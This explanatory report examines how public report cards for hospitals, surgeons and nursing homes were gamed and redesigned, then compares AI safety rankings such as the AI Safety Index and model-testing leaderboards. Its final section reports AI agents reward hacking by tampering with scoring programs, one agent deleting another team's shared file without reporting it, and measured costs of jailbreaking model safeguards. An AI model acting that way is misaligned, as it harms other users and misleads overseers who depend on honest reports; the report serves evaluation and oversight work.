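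Hospitals might also transfer dying patients so that they die elsewhere. Counting all deaths within 30 days, wherever they occur, removes the reason to do this, but it misses later deaths. Normand and Shahian point out that modern intensive care can keep a patient alive for weeks or months after a failed operation.

Cleveland is the best-documented case of deaths shifting to a period that a report card didn't cover. Its report card counted only deaths in hospital, and as these fell, deaths soon after discharge rose. Baker, Einstadter and colleagues (2001) give the length of stay for each of the six conditions they studied, and the reviews by Prang and colleagues and Campanella and colleagues give the changes in death rates.

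| Condition | Average stay in days, 1991 → 1997 | Change in deaths soon after discharge, in percentage points | Change in deaths within 30 days, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 10.4 → 6.3 | +3.8 | +4.3 |
| Heart attack | 10.6 → 8.1 | +3.0 | −0.6 |
| Pneumonia | 10.3 → 7.3 | +2.3 | −0.5 |
| Heart failure | 9.2 → 6.6 | +1.7 | −1.4 |
| Bleeding in the gut | 8.3 → 6.2 | +1.4 | −0.3 |
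| Chronic lung disease | 7.5 → 5.4 | +0.7 | −1.6 |

Hospital stays shortened most for stroke, which also had the biggest rise in deaths after discharge, and least for gut bleeding and lung disease, which had the smallest rises. With only six conditions this is a rough pattern, but it fits the idea that patients who would once have died in hospital were now dying at home or in a nursing home. Patients were about as sick on arrival as before, or sicker, so better health did not justify sending them home sooner.

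But hospitals also had reasons to shorten stays that were unrelated to the report card. Medicare pays them largely by diagnosis, so an extra week's stay usually brings in little extra money. The comparison by Clough and colleagues also counts against deliberate gaming. Hospital deaths fell almost as fast in the rest of Ohio, where hospitals had no such score to protect. If Cleveland's hospitals had been sending dying patients home to improve their figures, their hospital death rates should have fallen clearly faster. Most of the shift was probably an unintended result of shorter stays, which was counted as improvement in the report card.

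If stroke deaths had only shifted from the hospital to patients' homes, 30-day mortality wouldn't have changed, but it rose by about a third. Earlier discharge may have harmed some stroke patients, or those treated in later years may have been sicker in ways the risk model didn't capture.

The government wanted English ambulance services to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and this target counted towards their star ratings. Bevan and Hood (2006) showed that recorded response times bunched just under the limit. Journey times depend on distance and traffic, so the number of arrivals should change smoothly from one minute to the next. A cluster just below eight minutes, with a dip just above it, suggests that someone altered the times. Even if crews hurried when they were about to miss the target, they would have had trouble producing such a sharp drop.

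OHE reports that some ambulance services used inflatable tents that put patients in a "target-free limbo". This was presumably because a patient in a tent had left the ambulance but had not yet entered the hospital. OHE also reports that emergency departments in London moved resources to meet their targets during the week when assessors were measuring them. Patients may well have had faster care that week, but their waits were a poor guide to waits during the rest of the year.

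The worst of OHE's examples involved no false records. A target for new outpatient appointments led hospitals to delay follow-up visits, which the target didn't cover, and 25 patients allegedly lost their sight as a result.

### Antibiotics for pneumonia

Some of the gaming that doctors predicted never appeared. When American hospitals began to publish how quickly they gave antibiotics to patients with pneumonia, critics worried that doctors might give them to anyone with a cough rather than take the time to tell pneumonia from heart failure or a bad cold. They also worried that doctors might diagnose pneumonia too readily, or see patients with breathing problems ahead of others who needed help more urgently.

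Friedberg and colleagues (2009) looked for all three responses in a national survey of hospital visits from 2001 to 2005. Among patients with respiratory symptoms, doctors diagnosed pneumonia in 10% before hospitals published the scores and 11% afterwards. The share who received antibiotics went from 34% to 35%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and these patients did not move ahead of others in the queue.

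The result rules out a large national rise in unnecessary antibiotics, but not a small one. If the difference between 10% and 11% were real, pneumonia diagnoses would have risen by a tenth. The data also stop soon after publication began, and a national average could hide changes in practice at a few hospitals. Still, gaming would have been easy here, and the records came from a survey rather than from the hospitals' own score reports. Doctors may have held back because giving a patient the wrong treatment is more serious than ticking an extra box on a form.

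### Hospitals that look harder for complications

Bad data can distort a score even when nobody is trying to improve it. AHRQ PSNet, a federal website on patient safety, describes work by Romano and colleagues on infections after surgery. When researchers calculated hospitals' infection rates from administrative records, differences in coding accounted for more than half of the variation between hospitals. A hospital may therefore rank near the bottom just because its staff record infections more thoroughly.

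Counts of blood clots are subject to a related problem called surveillance bias. Clots in the legs or lungs are a common complication of surgery, and many go unnoticed unless a doctor orders a scan. Bilimoria and colleagues (2013) found that hospitals that looked for clots more often reported more of them.

Suppose two hospitals each operate on 1,000 patients, and 20 patients at each develop a clot. The first hospital scans anyone with a slightly swollen leg and finds 16 of the clots. The second scans only patients who are obviously ill and finds 6. Their published clot rates are 1.6% and 0.6%, so the first hospital appears almost three times as dangerous, although its patients are more likely to get treatment before a clot reaches their lungs.

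If only a test can reveal a complication, a hospital can lower its published rate by testing less, and its patients will be worse off. Risk adjustment doesn't correct for this, because it accounts for how sick the patients were, not how many scans they had. Death rates after surgery are largely unaffected, since a hospital doesn't need to search for deaths.

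## Which design changes reduced the perverse responses?

Publishers of report cards have tried several ways to stop doctors from refusing patients and hospitals from improving their records instead of their care. In the simplest and best-studied change, New York stopped counting the heart patients doctors had most reason to avoid.

### Leaving out patients in shock

New York began excluding patients in cardiogenic shock from its published PCI results in 2006, at first as a trial, and made the change permanent in 2008. Zimmet (2016), in *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting*, puts the death rate at about 0.6% after a planned PCI and more than 40% for patients in shock. One patient in shock therefore adds about as many expected deaths to a doctor's raw results as 70 routine patients. Risk adjustment should correct for this, but the New York State Department of Health acknowledges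 that its registry doesn't always capture how much danger these patients are in. The department, which applies the same exclusion to heart surgery, wanted doctors to accept them without worrying about their scores.

James McCabe and colleagues tested whether that happened, using the discharge records of 45,977 people who had a heart attack with shock in New York and four other states between 2002 and 2012. The share of New York's patients who had PCI rose from 30.5% before the change to 39.7% after it. After adjustment for differences among patients, New Yorkers became 28% more likely to have the procedure, and patients in the other states became 9% more likely. Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* adds that the adjusted risk of dying in hospital fell by 24% in New York and by 9% elsewhere.

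The extra procedures can't explain all of that fall in deaths. If New York had only matched the trend in the other states, about 6 fewer patients in every 100 would have had PCI and about 7 more would have died, so to explain the whole fall, each extra procedure would have had to save more than one life. New York's hospitals may have improved their care for shock in other ways. They may also have begun to record shock in patients who were less ill, since the exclusion gave doctors a reason to. Adding milder cases would lower the death rate without saving anyone, and would probably raise the PCI rate too.

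Bangalore, Guo and colleagues matched 1,063 patients with cardiogenic shock in New York with 1,063 similar patients in Michigan, which does not publish results for percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI) (*Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York*, 2016).

| Share of patients in shock who had PCI | 2002–2005 (New York counts shock) | 2006–2007 (trial exclusion) | 2008–2011 (permanent exclusion) |
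|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 31.1% | 39.8% | 40.7% |
| Michigan | 41.2% | 52.6% | 57.8% |

New York's rate rose by 10 percentage points after the exclusion, but Michigan's rose by 17, and Michigan had no such policy to change. The gap between the two states grew from 10 points to 17, when the exclusion should have narrowed it. This casts doubt on Zimmet's view that New York's increase was a nearly immediate benefit of the exclusion.

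The two studies found very similar results for New York but different results for the other states. McCabe and colleagues' comparison deserves more weight because it covers far more patients, and chance could explain the difference between the two states' increases in the smaller study. Still, Bangalore and colleagues got largely similar results when they replaced Michigan with New Jersey or California. The exclusion probably got some patients a procedure they would otherwise have missed, but the estimate of 6 in every 100 is uncertain.

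Both studies found that New York continued to treat fewer of these patients than other states. In Healio's *Rates of invasive treatment for cardiogenic shock lag in NY* (2016), Bangalore blames the state's strict definition more than lingering caution. The state excludes a case only if the doctor has proved before the procedure that the patient is in shock, so a patient who goes into shock during the procedure still counts. A patient whose shock responds to treatment also counts, because the PCI exclusion covers only "refractory" shock, which persists despite treatment.

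Doctors seem to have adapted to the definition of shock. One way to prove shock is right heart catheterisation, which means threading a tube into the right side of the heart to measure the pressure there. According to Zimmet, this test became less common among heart attack patients in general but more common among those in shock once the exclusion began. The extra tests were not necessarily gaming, because the results can guide treatment, but they take time in an emergency.

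More recent figures suggest that most of these patients now get invasive care. Adi, Ramsis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Management of ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction-Related Cardiogenic Shock in New York*, studied patients at 11 hospitals from 2016 to 2022 whose shock followed the most urgent type of heart attack. Doctors treated 87% of them invasively, and 63% had PCI. For the rest, the reason doctors recorded most often was uncertainty about the state of the patient's brain (35%), followed by the wishes of the patient or family (29%). Adi and colleagues still believe that risk aversion plays a part in many of these decisions. That is hard to check, because few doctors would write in a patient's notes that they were protecting a score, and the study didn't compare New York with another state.

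The main drawback of the exclusion is that published scores don't reflect what happens to these patients, so a hospital that treats shock badly can still get a good score. Hannan, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Short-term Deaths After Percutaneous Coronary Intervention Discharge*, examined 137,164 New York PCI patients treated between December 2014 and November 2017. Of these, 1,175 had refractory shock or brain damage from lack of oxygen, which are roughly the groups that the state leaves out. They accounted for 570 of the 2,121 deaths within 30 days. Leaving out fewer than one patient in a hundred therefore removes more than a quarter of the deaths.

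Doctors may also have overestimated the threat to their scores. Healio's *PCI mortality rates unaffected by inclusion of patients with cardiogenic shock* (2017) describes a study that recalculated New York's results with the excluded patients put back. Cardiologists' adjusted death rates barely changed (the correlation with the rates under the existing policy was 0.99), and hospitals' rates changed slightly (0.92). However, doctors had some reason to worry about being wrongly labelled. When the researchers compared two ways of excluding shock patients, 10% to 15% of the doctors who stood out from the average under one method did not under the other.

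This suggests that the exclusion works mainly by reassuring doctors, which is useful if it gets patients treated. In an editorial on the same study, Frederic Resnic and Arjun Majithia proposed that states keep collecting and reviewing every case but leave the most extreme ones out of the public report. States would then still check how hospitals treat shock, much as the confidential programmes in Ontario and northern New England checked bypass results without publishing them.

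### Leaving out some cardiac arrests

In 2010 New York also stopped counting some PCI patients who were in a coma after cardiac arrest. Strom, McCabe and Waldo (2017), in *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York*, compared 5,619 New Yorkers who had a heart attack and cardiac arrest with about 20,800 such patients in other states. Before the change, the New Yorkers were 21% less likely than the others to have PCI. Afterwards they were 18% less likely, a shift that could easily be due to chance. Deaths in hospital also fell no faster in New York than elsewhere.

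The rule may have shown no effect because it was narrow. The researchers studied everyone with cardiac arrest, but the state excluded only some of those in a coma from its reports, so any effect on that group would be diluted. Doctors may also have been unsure whether a patient would qualify for exclusion when they had to decide on treatment.

New York's doctors may instead have avoided these patients for reasons unrelated to scores. If so, part of the state's shortfall in treating shock may have had other causes too, and no exclusion would remove that part.

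### Counting everyone with the illness

An exclusion protects only the patients it covers. A more general remedy is to base the score on everyone with the illness instead of everyone who had the operation.

In the earlier example, a hospital's surgeons refused ten frail bypass patients, and its adjusted death rate fell from 3.0% to 2.5% because those patients were no longer counted. If the state instead tracked all 200 candidates for surgery, the ten would still count. Three of them die without surgery, whereas two would have died with it, so total deaths would rise from 6 to 7. Expected deaths would stay at 5, so the adjusted rate would rise from 3.0% to 3.5%. The hospital's rate would then worsen if it refused patients whom surgery would have helped, but not if it spared a patient a futile operation.

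Dranove and colleagues report one piece of evidence that publishing deaths by illness instead of by operation reduces perverse responses. California and Wisconsin did this in the early 1990s. When Dranove and colleagues accounted for these two report cards in their analysis, they found no robust sign that either had changed how many patients had surgery or shifted surgery towards healthier patients, as the report cards in New York and Pennsylvania had. Among heart attack patients in California and Wisconsin, readmissions with heart failure also fell by 0.6 percentage points relative to states without report cards.

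This evidence is weak. California's report card took effect only in 1994, the last year of the data. Both states built their reports from routine discharge records, which are less accurate than a clinical registry, and the federal government had already published similar figures for every state until mid-1992. For these reasons, Dranove and colleagues thought the two report cards probably had little effect on anyone's behaviour. If doctors ignored them, the absence of case avoidance is not evidence that the design works, and the fall in heart failure must have had another cause. The researchers recommended that others study report cards of this kind, but did not present them as a proven solution.

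The design also has drawbacks. A death rate for heart attacks reflects the work of everyone who treated the patient, so it gives little help to someone choosing a surgeon. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals good at treating heart attacks may also be good at bypass surgery, but they did not test this. Also, only about a quarter of elderly bypass patients in 1994 had recently had a heart attack. Most of the others had planned operations, and to detect surgeons turning away patients like these, a state would need a list of everyone who might have been offered surgery. England's bowel cancer audit comes close to such a list because it includes patients who never had an operation, but a similar list for bypass surgery would be harder to compile because a borderline case for a bypass is harder to define than a tumour.

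### Audits and outside records

Changing the denominator doesn't stop a hospital from exaggerating how sick its patients are. New York's Department of Health audits records, matches them against other databases, and looks for hospitals that report a risk factor unusually often. It keeps monitoring hospitals where it finds serious coding errors.

It is hard to measure how much cheating these checks prevent. The state did its first audit in 1989, the year the data began, so there is no earlier period without audits for comparison. Matching records is also imperfect. When Hannan and colleagues linked the PCI registry to the state's discharge database, they could not match 11,051 of 148,601 patients (7%) and had to leave them out of their study.

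The federal government replaced nursing homes' self-reported staffing levels with payroll data. To overstate its staffing, a home would now have to falsify its payroll, which is riskier than writing a larger number on a form. Payroll data show how many hours staff worked but not how well they looked after residents. Homes also still report other scores themselves, such as the share of residents on antipsychotic drugs.

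In January 2023, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the star ratings, began auditing schizophrenia diagnoses to stop homes from using false ones to improve that measure. CMS said it would lower the ratings of homes with a pattern of wrong coding, but it did not threaten fines (Fortune, 2023). According to *What We Know About Schizophrenia Audits*, a guide from LeadingAge, an industry body, the audits are meant to target homes with unusually high rates of new diagnoses. This is sensible because schizophrenia usually begins in the teens, twenties or early thirties, and a first diagnosis in old age is rare.

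*CMS to Audit Nursing Homes Overuse of Antipsychotics* (2023), from the law firm Ballard Spahr, explains that a nursing home chosen for an audit could avoid it by admitting its errors and adopting a correction plan. This saves the government work and may lead homes to correct records that an auditor would have missed. But it also lets a home that cheated keep what it has already gained from the false rating.

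*Nursing homes underreport antipsychotic use but overreport diagnoses qualifying for appropriate use* compares the homes' records with Medicare claims for residents aged 65 and over. Among residents whose records listed a condition that justifies antipsychotics, nearly a fifth of the drug use had no matching diagnosis in the claims. Some of these unmatched diagnoses may have been honest mistakes or better documentation. As the title indicates, homes also under-reported the drugs themselves, which an audit of diagnoses alone would not catch.

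It is less clear that the rating caused a widespread rise in false diagnoses. According to Michigan Medicine's *Antipsychotic Use in Nursing Homes*, Theresa Shireman and colleagues found no increase in new exempting diagnoses among residents with dementia after a federal campaign against antipsychotics began in 2012, or after the drugs became part of the star rating in 2015. Some homes could still have cheated without changing the average, and Shekinah Fashaw-Walters told Fortune that schizophrenia diagnoses had risen among Black residents compared with white ones. If the cheating is concentrated in a minority of homes, targeted audits are a better response than dropping the measure.

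False diagnoses certainly occurred. *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents With Schizophrenia*, a 2026 report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), reviewed 40 government inspections. It found that some homes had used the diagnosis to hide misuse of antipsychotics and raise their star ratings, and that some medical directors had made it to justify a prescription. But 40 inspections can't show how common the practice is, or whether it became rarer after audits began in January 2023. The missing evidence is a count of new diagnoses before and after that date, in audited homes and in similar unaudited ones.

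The audits have been difficult to run. By August 2024 homes were complaining that they had not got their lost stars back as promised, according to the trade publication McKnight's. Keeping a penalty in place after a home has corrected its records is unfair. LeadingAge New York's *CMS to Lift Temporary Pause in Quality Measures Rating Adjustments* (2025) reports that CMS also paused the rating changes that followed from audits and did not plan to resume them until September 2025. Pausing the penalty gives homes that have not corrected their records little reason to do so.

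### Counting deaths for a fixed period

New York's report card now counts every death within 30 days of heart surgery, whereas Cleveland's counted only deaths in hospital. A patient who goes from hospital to a hospice and dies within 30 days counts as a hospital death. In 2015, 105 of the state's 130 deaths after bypass surgery occurred during the original hospital stay, so a count of hospital deaths alone would have missed the other 25, almost a fifth of the total.

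PCI patients go home sooner, so a count of in-hospital deaths misses more of them. Hannan and colleagues found that 730 of the 2,121 deaths within 30 days, or 34%, came after discharge. Among patients who had a planned procedure, the share was 56%. Only 1,000 patients were transferred to another acute hospital, but 126 of them died within 30 days of the procedure. If the state counted only deaths at the original hospital, it would record those 126 patients as survivors.

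The follow-up period also changes which hospitals look good or bad. Counting only deaths in hospital identified eight hospitals with significantly high death rates. Counting all deaths within 30 days also identified eight, but only six hospitals were on both lists. Each method identified seven hospitals with significantly low rates, and only four of these were on both lists.

None of this shows that hospitals had been discharging dying patients to improve their scores. If they had, hospitals with few in-hospital deaths should have had many deaths soon after discharge, but the two rates were essentially unrelated (a correlation of −0.08). New York's published PCI results already included deaths within 30 days, so its hospitals had little to gain from doing so. A fair test would compare discharges before and after a publisher lengthened its follow-up period, but Hannan and colleagues did not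 make that comparison.

A fixed follow-up period needs good death records. New York collects them from the state, New York City and a national index, and leaves out patients who live abroad because it can't trace them. Following the last patients for 30 days also delays publication, so the state ends its reporting year in November to keep follow-up within the calendar year.

The longer count includes some deaths the hospital could not have prevented. Hannan and colleagues found that patients from rural areas had about 40% higher odds of dying after discharge than other patients with similar illnesses, probably because they had trouble getting care near home. A hospital that serves many rural patients may look worse for reasons outside its control.

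### Pooling years of results

New York pools three years of results, which makes a surgeon's score more stable but protects a surgeon who accepts a risky patient less than it first appears to.

For a surgeon who does 70 bypass operations a year, with 1.75 expected deaths and a statewide death rate of 2.5%, one extra death raises that year's adjusted rate by about 1.4 percentage points. In a three-year score, with 5.25 expected deaths, it adds only about 0.5 points but stays in the score for three years. Pooling the results this way should help if surgeons mainly fear falling to the bottom of the table, but it would make little difference to those who care about their average score. This is a statistical argument, and none of the studies here tests whether surgeons accept more high-risk patients when the state pools their results.

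### Reporting hospitals instead of surgeons

Publishing results only for whole hospitals also spreads the risk of a bad outcome and gives the hospital a reason to send its hardest cases to its best surgeons. One New York hospital with poor results found that its most skilled surgeon was fully booked with planned operations, so urgent cases, which are usually harder, went to two colleagues who were not well trained in adult heart surgery. The hospital hired someone to take over some of the planned operations, gave the best surgeon more of the difficult cases, and stopped the other two from doing bypasses.

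Publishing each surgeon's results may work against this arrangement, because the best surgeon then has a personal score to protect. Zhang (2011), in *Are Two Report Cards Better than One?*, tested this idea using the timing of releases in New York, where surgeons' results became public a year after hospitals'. Surgeons' results were released only because of Newsday's lawsuit, so the timing is unlikely to reflect changes in surgeons' behaviour.

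Zhang studied heart attack patients who arrived through emergency departments between 1986 and 1993, and measured how far each hospital matched its sicker patients with its better surgeons. Across the state, the report cards had no overall effect on this matching. In Manhattan and Brooklyn, matching improved relative to other hospitals after the hospital reports and weakened again after the surgeon reports. Zhang suggests that competition explains the difference, because hospitals there had more rivals nearby.

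The pattern is consistent with individual scores making good surgeons more cautious, but it appears in only one part of the state, and only a year separated the two releases. Zhang also used the report card to judge which surgeons were good. If some had earned their scores by refusing sick patients, the measure of matching would be wrong. Individual reporting does not always lead surgeons to avoid cases, since English bowel cancer surgeons kept operating on the same share of patients after their own results became public.

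New York has since partly returned to hospital reporting. Beginning with its report on 2018 to 2021, it excludes emergency PCI from individual doctors' results but still includes it in hospitals' results. Becker's Hospital Review's *New York drops emergency PCI cases from physician-level reports* attributes the change to concerns about case avoidance and upcoding, and reports that the state planned to monitor for unintended effects over four years. The new exclusion covers patients who had a heart attack or cardiac arrest in the previous 24 hours, as well as those with the milder form of shock that the earlier exclusion missed.

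This is a sensible compromise, because a cardiologist called to an emergency no longer risks their personal score and the hospital is still accountable for the result. But it leaves much less information about each doctor. In the data that Hannan and colleagues analysed, emergencies made up 19% of patients and 59% of deaths. A cardiologist who did 200 of the remaining procedures would have only about 1.6 expected deaths, and the state could not flag the result with fewer than five. Even if the cardiologist's patients died at twice the expected rate, the count would reach five only about one time in five.

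Hospital results can hide a surgeon with a high death rate. Suppose four surgeons at a hospital each do 100 bypasses, and one has a death rate of 5% while the others have the average rate of 2.5%. The hospital will have about 12.5 deaths where the model predicts 10, a difference that could easily be chance. The hospital can notice the problem by privately reviewing each surgeon's results, but patients who see only the hospital's total can't.

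### What researchers have tested

Researchers have compared behaviour before and after the first four changes in the table. The argument for the other three is based on how they alter the incentives or the statistics.

| Feature | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out patients in shock | PCI became 28% more likely in New York and 9% more likely in four other states; a smaller study found no gain relative to Michigan | More than a quarter of PCI deaths go unscored, and doctors can work to the definition of shock |
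| Leave out some patients in a coma after cardiac arrest | No detectable change in PCI or deaths | Some deaths go unscored, with no visible benefit |
| Count everyone with the illness | No clear shift towards healthier bypass patients in California and Wisconsin, but doctors may have ignored these report cards | Says little about individual surgeons; needs a list of patients who were never treated |
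| Report hospitals instead of surgeons | Better matching of sick patients with good surgeons in Manhattan, which weakened once surgeons' results were public; no effect statewide | A weak surgeon can hide in the hospital's average |
| Audit records and use outside data such as payrolls | Checks have found false or unsupported entries; how many they deter is unknown | Staff time, and penalties that may last too long or lapse |
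| Count all deaths within 30 days | Captures the 34% of PCI deaths that follow discharge and changes which hospitals stand out | Needs linked death records; includes deaths the hospital could not prevent |
| Pool several years | Makes scores more stable; effect on case avoidance unknown | Older results, and each death stays in the score for longer |

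## How are AI developers graded on safety today?

Medical publishers mostly tried changing how they counted and reported deaths: which patients to leave out, how long to follow the rest, and whose name to put beside the result. Nobody has such a count for AI developers. Organisations grade them on safety by reading what the companies publish, sending them questions or testing their models, and a company can do fairly well on one kind of ranking and badly on another.

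### The AI Safety Index

The broadest ranking is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technology, particularly AI. The Summer 2026 edition, its fourth, came out in July and covers nine companies from the United States, China and Europe. It has 37 indicators in six domains:

- **Risk assessment (6 indicators):** whether the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and lets outsiders check the results.
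- **Current harms (9):** scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, along with safeguards such as watermarks, serious incidents and military use.
- **Safety frameworks (4):** the quality of the company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.
- **Existential safety (4):** plans and research for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.
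- **Governance and accountability (4):** the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- **Information sharing (10):** what the company discloses about its models, which voluntary agreements it has joined, and how it behaves when governments propose safety laws.

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from the companies' own publications but also from news reports and outside benchmark results. In April they sent each company a 35-question survey about matters that companies rarely disclose, such as their ties to the outside experts who test their models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

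Seven outside experts, five of them university professors, then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. They graded against a fixed standard, so in principle every company could get an A. The institute set no weights within a domain, so one expert could base a grade for current harms mainly on benchmarks and another mainly on military contracts. The institute averaged the experts' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

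| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
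| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

Scores run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and a company gets a letter only if its score reaches that letter's value. Anthropic missed a B− (2.7) by 0.04, and OpenAI missed a C+ (2.3) by 0.02. If four experts graded a domain, one of them could raise a company's score in that domain by a quarter of a point by grading it a full letter higher. With six domains, that would raise the overall score by 0.04, which would have been enough to give OpenAI a C+.

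New York prints a margin of error beside every hospital's rate. The institute gives none and keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed. Small differences in grades, such as the one between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, therefore mean little. The gap of more than two full grades between Anthropic and Mistral is too big to come from one or two harsh graders, although a panel with other ideas about what safety requires might not find the same gap.

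Answering the survey is one of the ten information-sharing indicators. If an expert gave all ten equal weight, moving from an F to an A on that indicator would add 0.4 to the domain score and about 0.07 to the overall score. xAI scored 0.65 overall, and a D− starts at 0.7, so on these assumptions it could have raised its F to a D− by answering the survey. The experts chose their own weights, so the real effect could have been larger or smaller. Rewarding replies is reasonable because they reveal facts that nobody could otherwise grade, but a reply doesn't make a company's models safer.

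Another indicator in the same domain records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. The institute organised that statement, so it is partly grading companies on their support for its own campaign.

The grading of Chinese companies is also hard to follow. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have not published a safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute explains that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. Yet Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D− for safety frameworks, while DeepSeek, which is subject to the same national laws, got an F.

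The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume that official statements are true. Unlike New York's auditors, it has no right to see the records behind those statements. It also acknowledges that companies decide what to disclose, which makes it hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about good ones. It left out how well companies protect their models from theft because they rarely publish that information. It warns readers to treat benchmark results as "a floor rather than a comprehensive picture", since benchmarks miss harms such as suicides and psychosis linked to chatbots.

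### Two rankings of what companies publish

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, rates only the safety frameworks. It asks four things of each one:

- Does the company look for risks systematically?
- Does it set measurable thresholds that trigger a response?
- Does it say how it will reduce the risks?
- Does it make particular people responsible, with independent oversight?

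SaferAI breaks these questions into 65 criteria, so scoring twelve developers takes 780 judgements. This detail makes the ratings easier to check than a single letter grade from a panel, because a company that disputes its score can point to the criterion and the relevant passage in its framework. But SaferAI grades only the written framework, so a company that ignored an excellent one would still score well, and a careful company would score badly if its framework were vague.

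The AI Safety Index draws partly on SaferAI's work. The institute that publishes the index took its four framework indicators from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence to prepare the material for its experts, who then gave their own grades. If both rankings put the same company first for its framework, that is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent rankings would be.

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI developers disclose. In its first two editions, from October 2023 and May 2024, researchers scored each developer by counting how many of 100 yes-or-no indicators it met. The indicators cover what went into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and how people access and use it. The researchers searched for public information themselves for the first edition, but asked developers to submit reports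 for the second, which let companies disclose information they had never published.

The index gives points for disclosure, whatever the results. A developer that publishes poor results from a safety test gets the same point as one that publishes good results, and a developer that keeps good results secret gets none. That is reasonable in a measure of transparency, since other people need the information to judge safety, but the total does not measure how safe a developer is.

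### Two rankings that test the models

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, tests models' safeguards itself rather than relying on what companies say about them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes its ranking, which it launched in July. Its researchers tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable way past each model's safeguards against helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A method counts as reliable if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of these areas. A higher cost means the model is better defended.

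The researchers found no reliable way to attack Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. Finding one cost under $300 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, or $24 for cyber attacks alone. These figures assume an attacker who puts in little effort and uses FAR.AI's own tools. A skilled attacker could probably do better, so FAR.AI calls the ranking a floor on what attackers can achieve and says that withstanding its tests does not certify a model as secure. Still, the gap between the first two models and Grok 4.5 is more than a hundredfold, which is large enough to matter even if the estimates are rough.

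The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers many more models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched it on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and separate reports on 78 models. Some benchmarks measure how often a model's safeguards fail under attack, and others measure how agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, behave when nobody is attacking them. Gray Swan writes the tests, runs them and publishes every result. It keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in models' training data, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the items are fair.

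The benchmark that drew the most attention measures reward hacking, which is getting credit for a task by cheating, such as by tampering with the program that scores it. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

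OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol at 1.1%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The design implies at least 125 runs per model. At 125 runs, 0.8% is a single case of cheating, so the order of the two GPT models could easily be luck, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large for luck to explain.

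A single grade for a company can also hide differences between its models. Google DeepMind's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, so the company's models range from fairly honest to the worst in the test, much as surgeons can differ within one hospital. Google DeepMind came third in the AI Safety Index, with the same grade for risk assessment as Anthropic and OpenAI, but its models did much worse than theirs in both FAR.AI's tests and this one. The two kinds of ranking measure different things, and a company can assess its risks fairly thoroughly and still release a model with weak safeguards.

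### Documents, processes, test results and harm

The AI Safety Index mixes several kinds of evidence. Here are its 37 indicators, sorted by what an expert has to look at to grade them:

| Kind of evidence | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and public statements | 18 | Safety framework, whistleblowing policy, signing the European Union's code of practice, answering the survey |
| Processes | 14 | Testing for dangerous capabilities, rewarding outsiders who find flaws, watermarking, monitoring models used inside the company |
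| Test results | 4 | Four sets of safety benchmarks |
| Real-world harm | 1 | Record of serious incidents, and the company's response |

Some indicators could go in another row. For example, the table counts published safety research as a process, but it is a document as well as evidence of work done. Moving a few indicators between the first two rows wouldn't change the pattern, though. In the terms used for hospitals, 32 of the 37 indicators are process measures or descriptions of how the company is organised.

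The Future of Life Institute says the current harms domain covers "demonstrated safety outcomes", but the four benchmarks measure only how a model responds to prepared questions. Similarly, a surgeon's score on a simulator may predict what happens to patients, but someone has to check that it does.

Only the incident record resembles a death rate, and only partly, because it also covers how well the company responded. If an expert weighted all nine current-harms indicators equally, the incident record would make up a ninth of one of the six domains, or about 2% of the overall grade.

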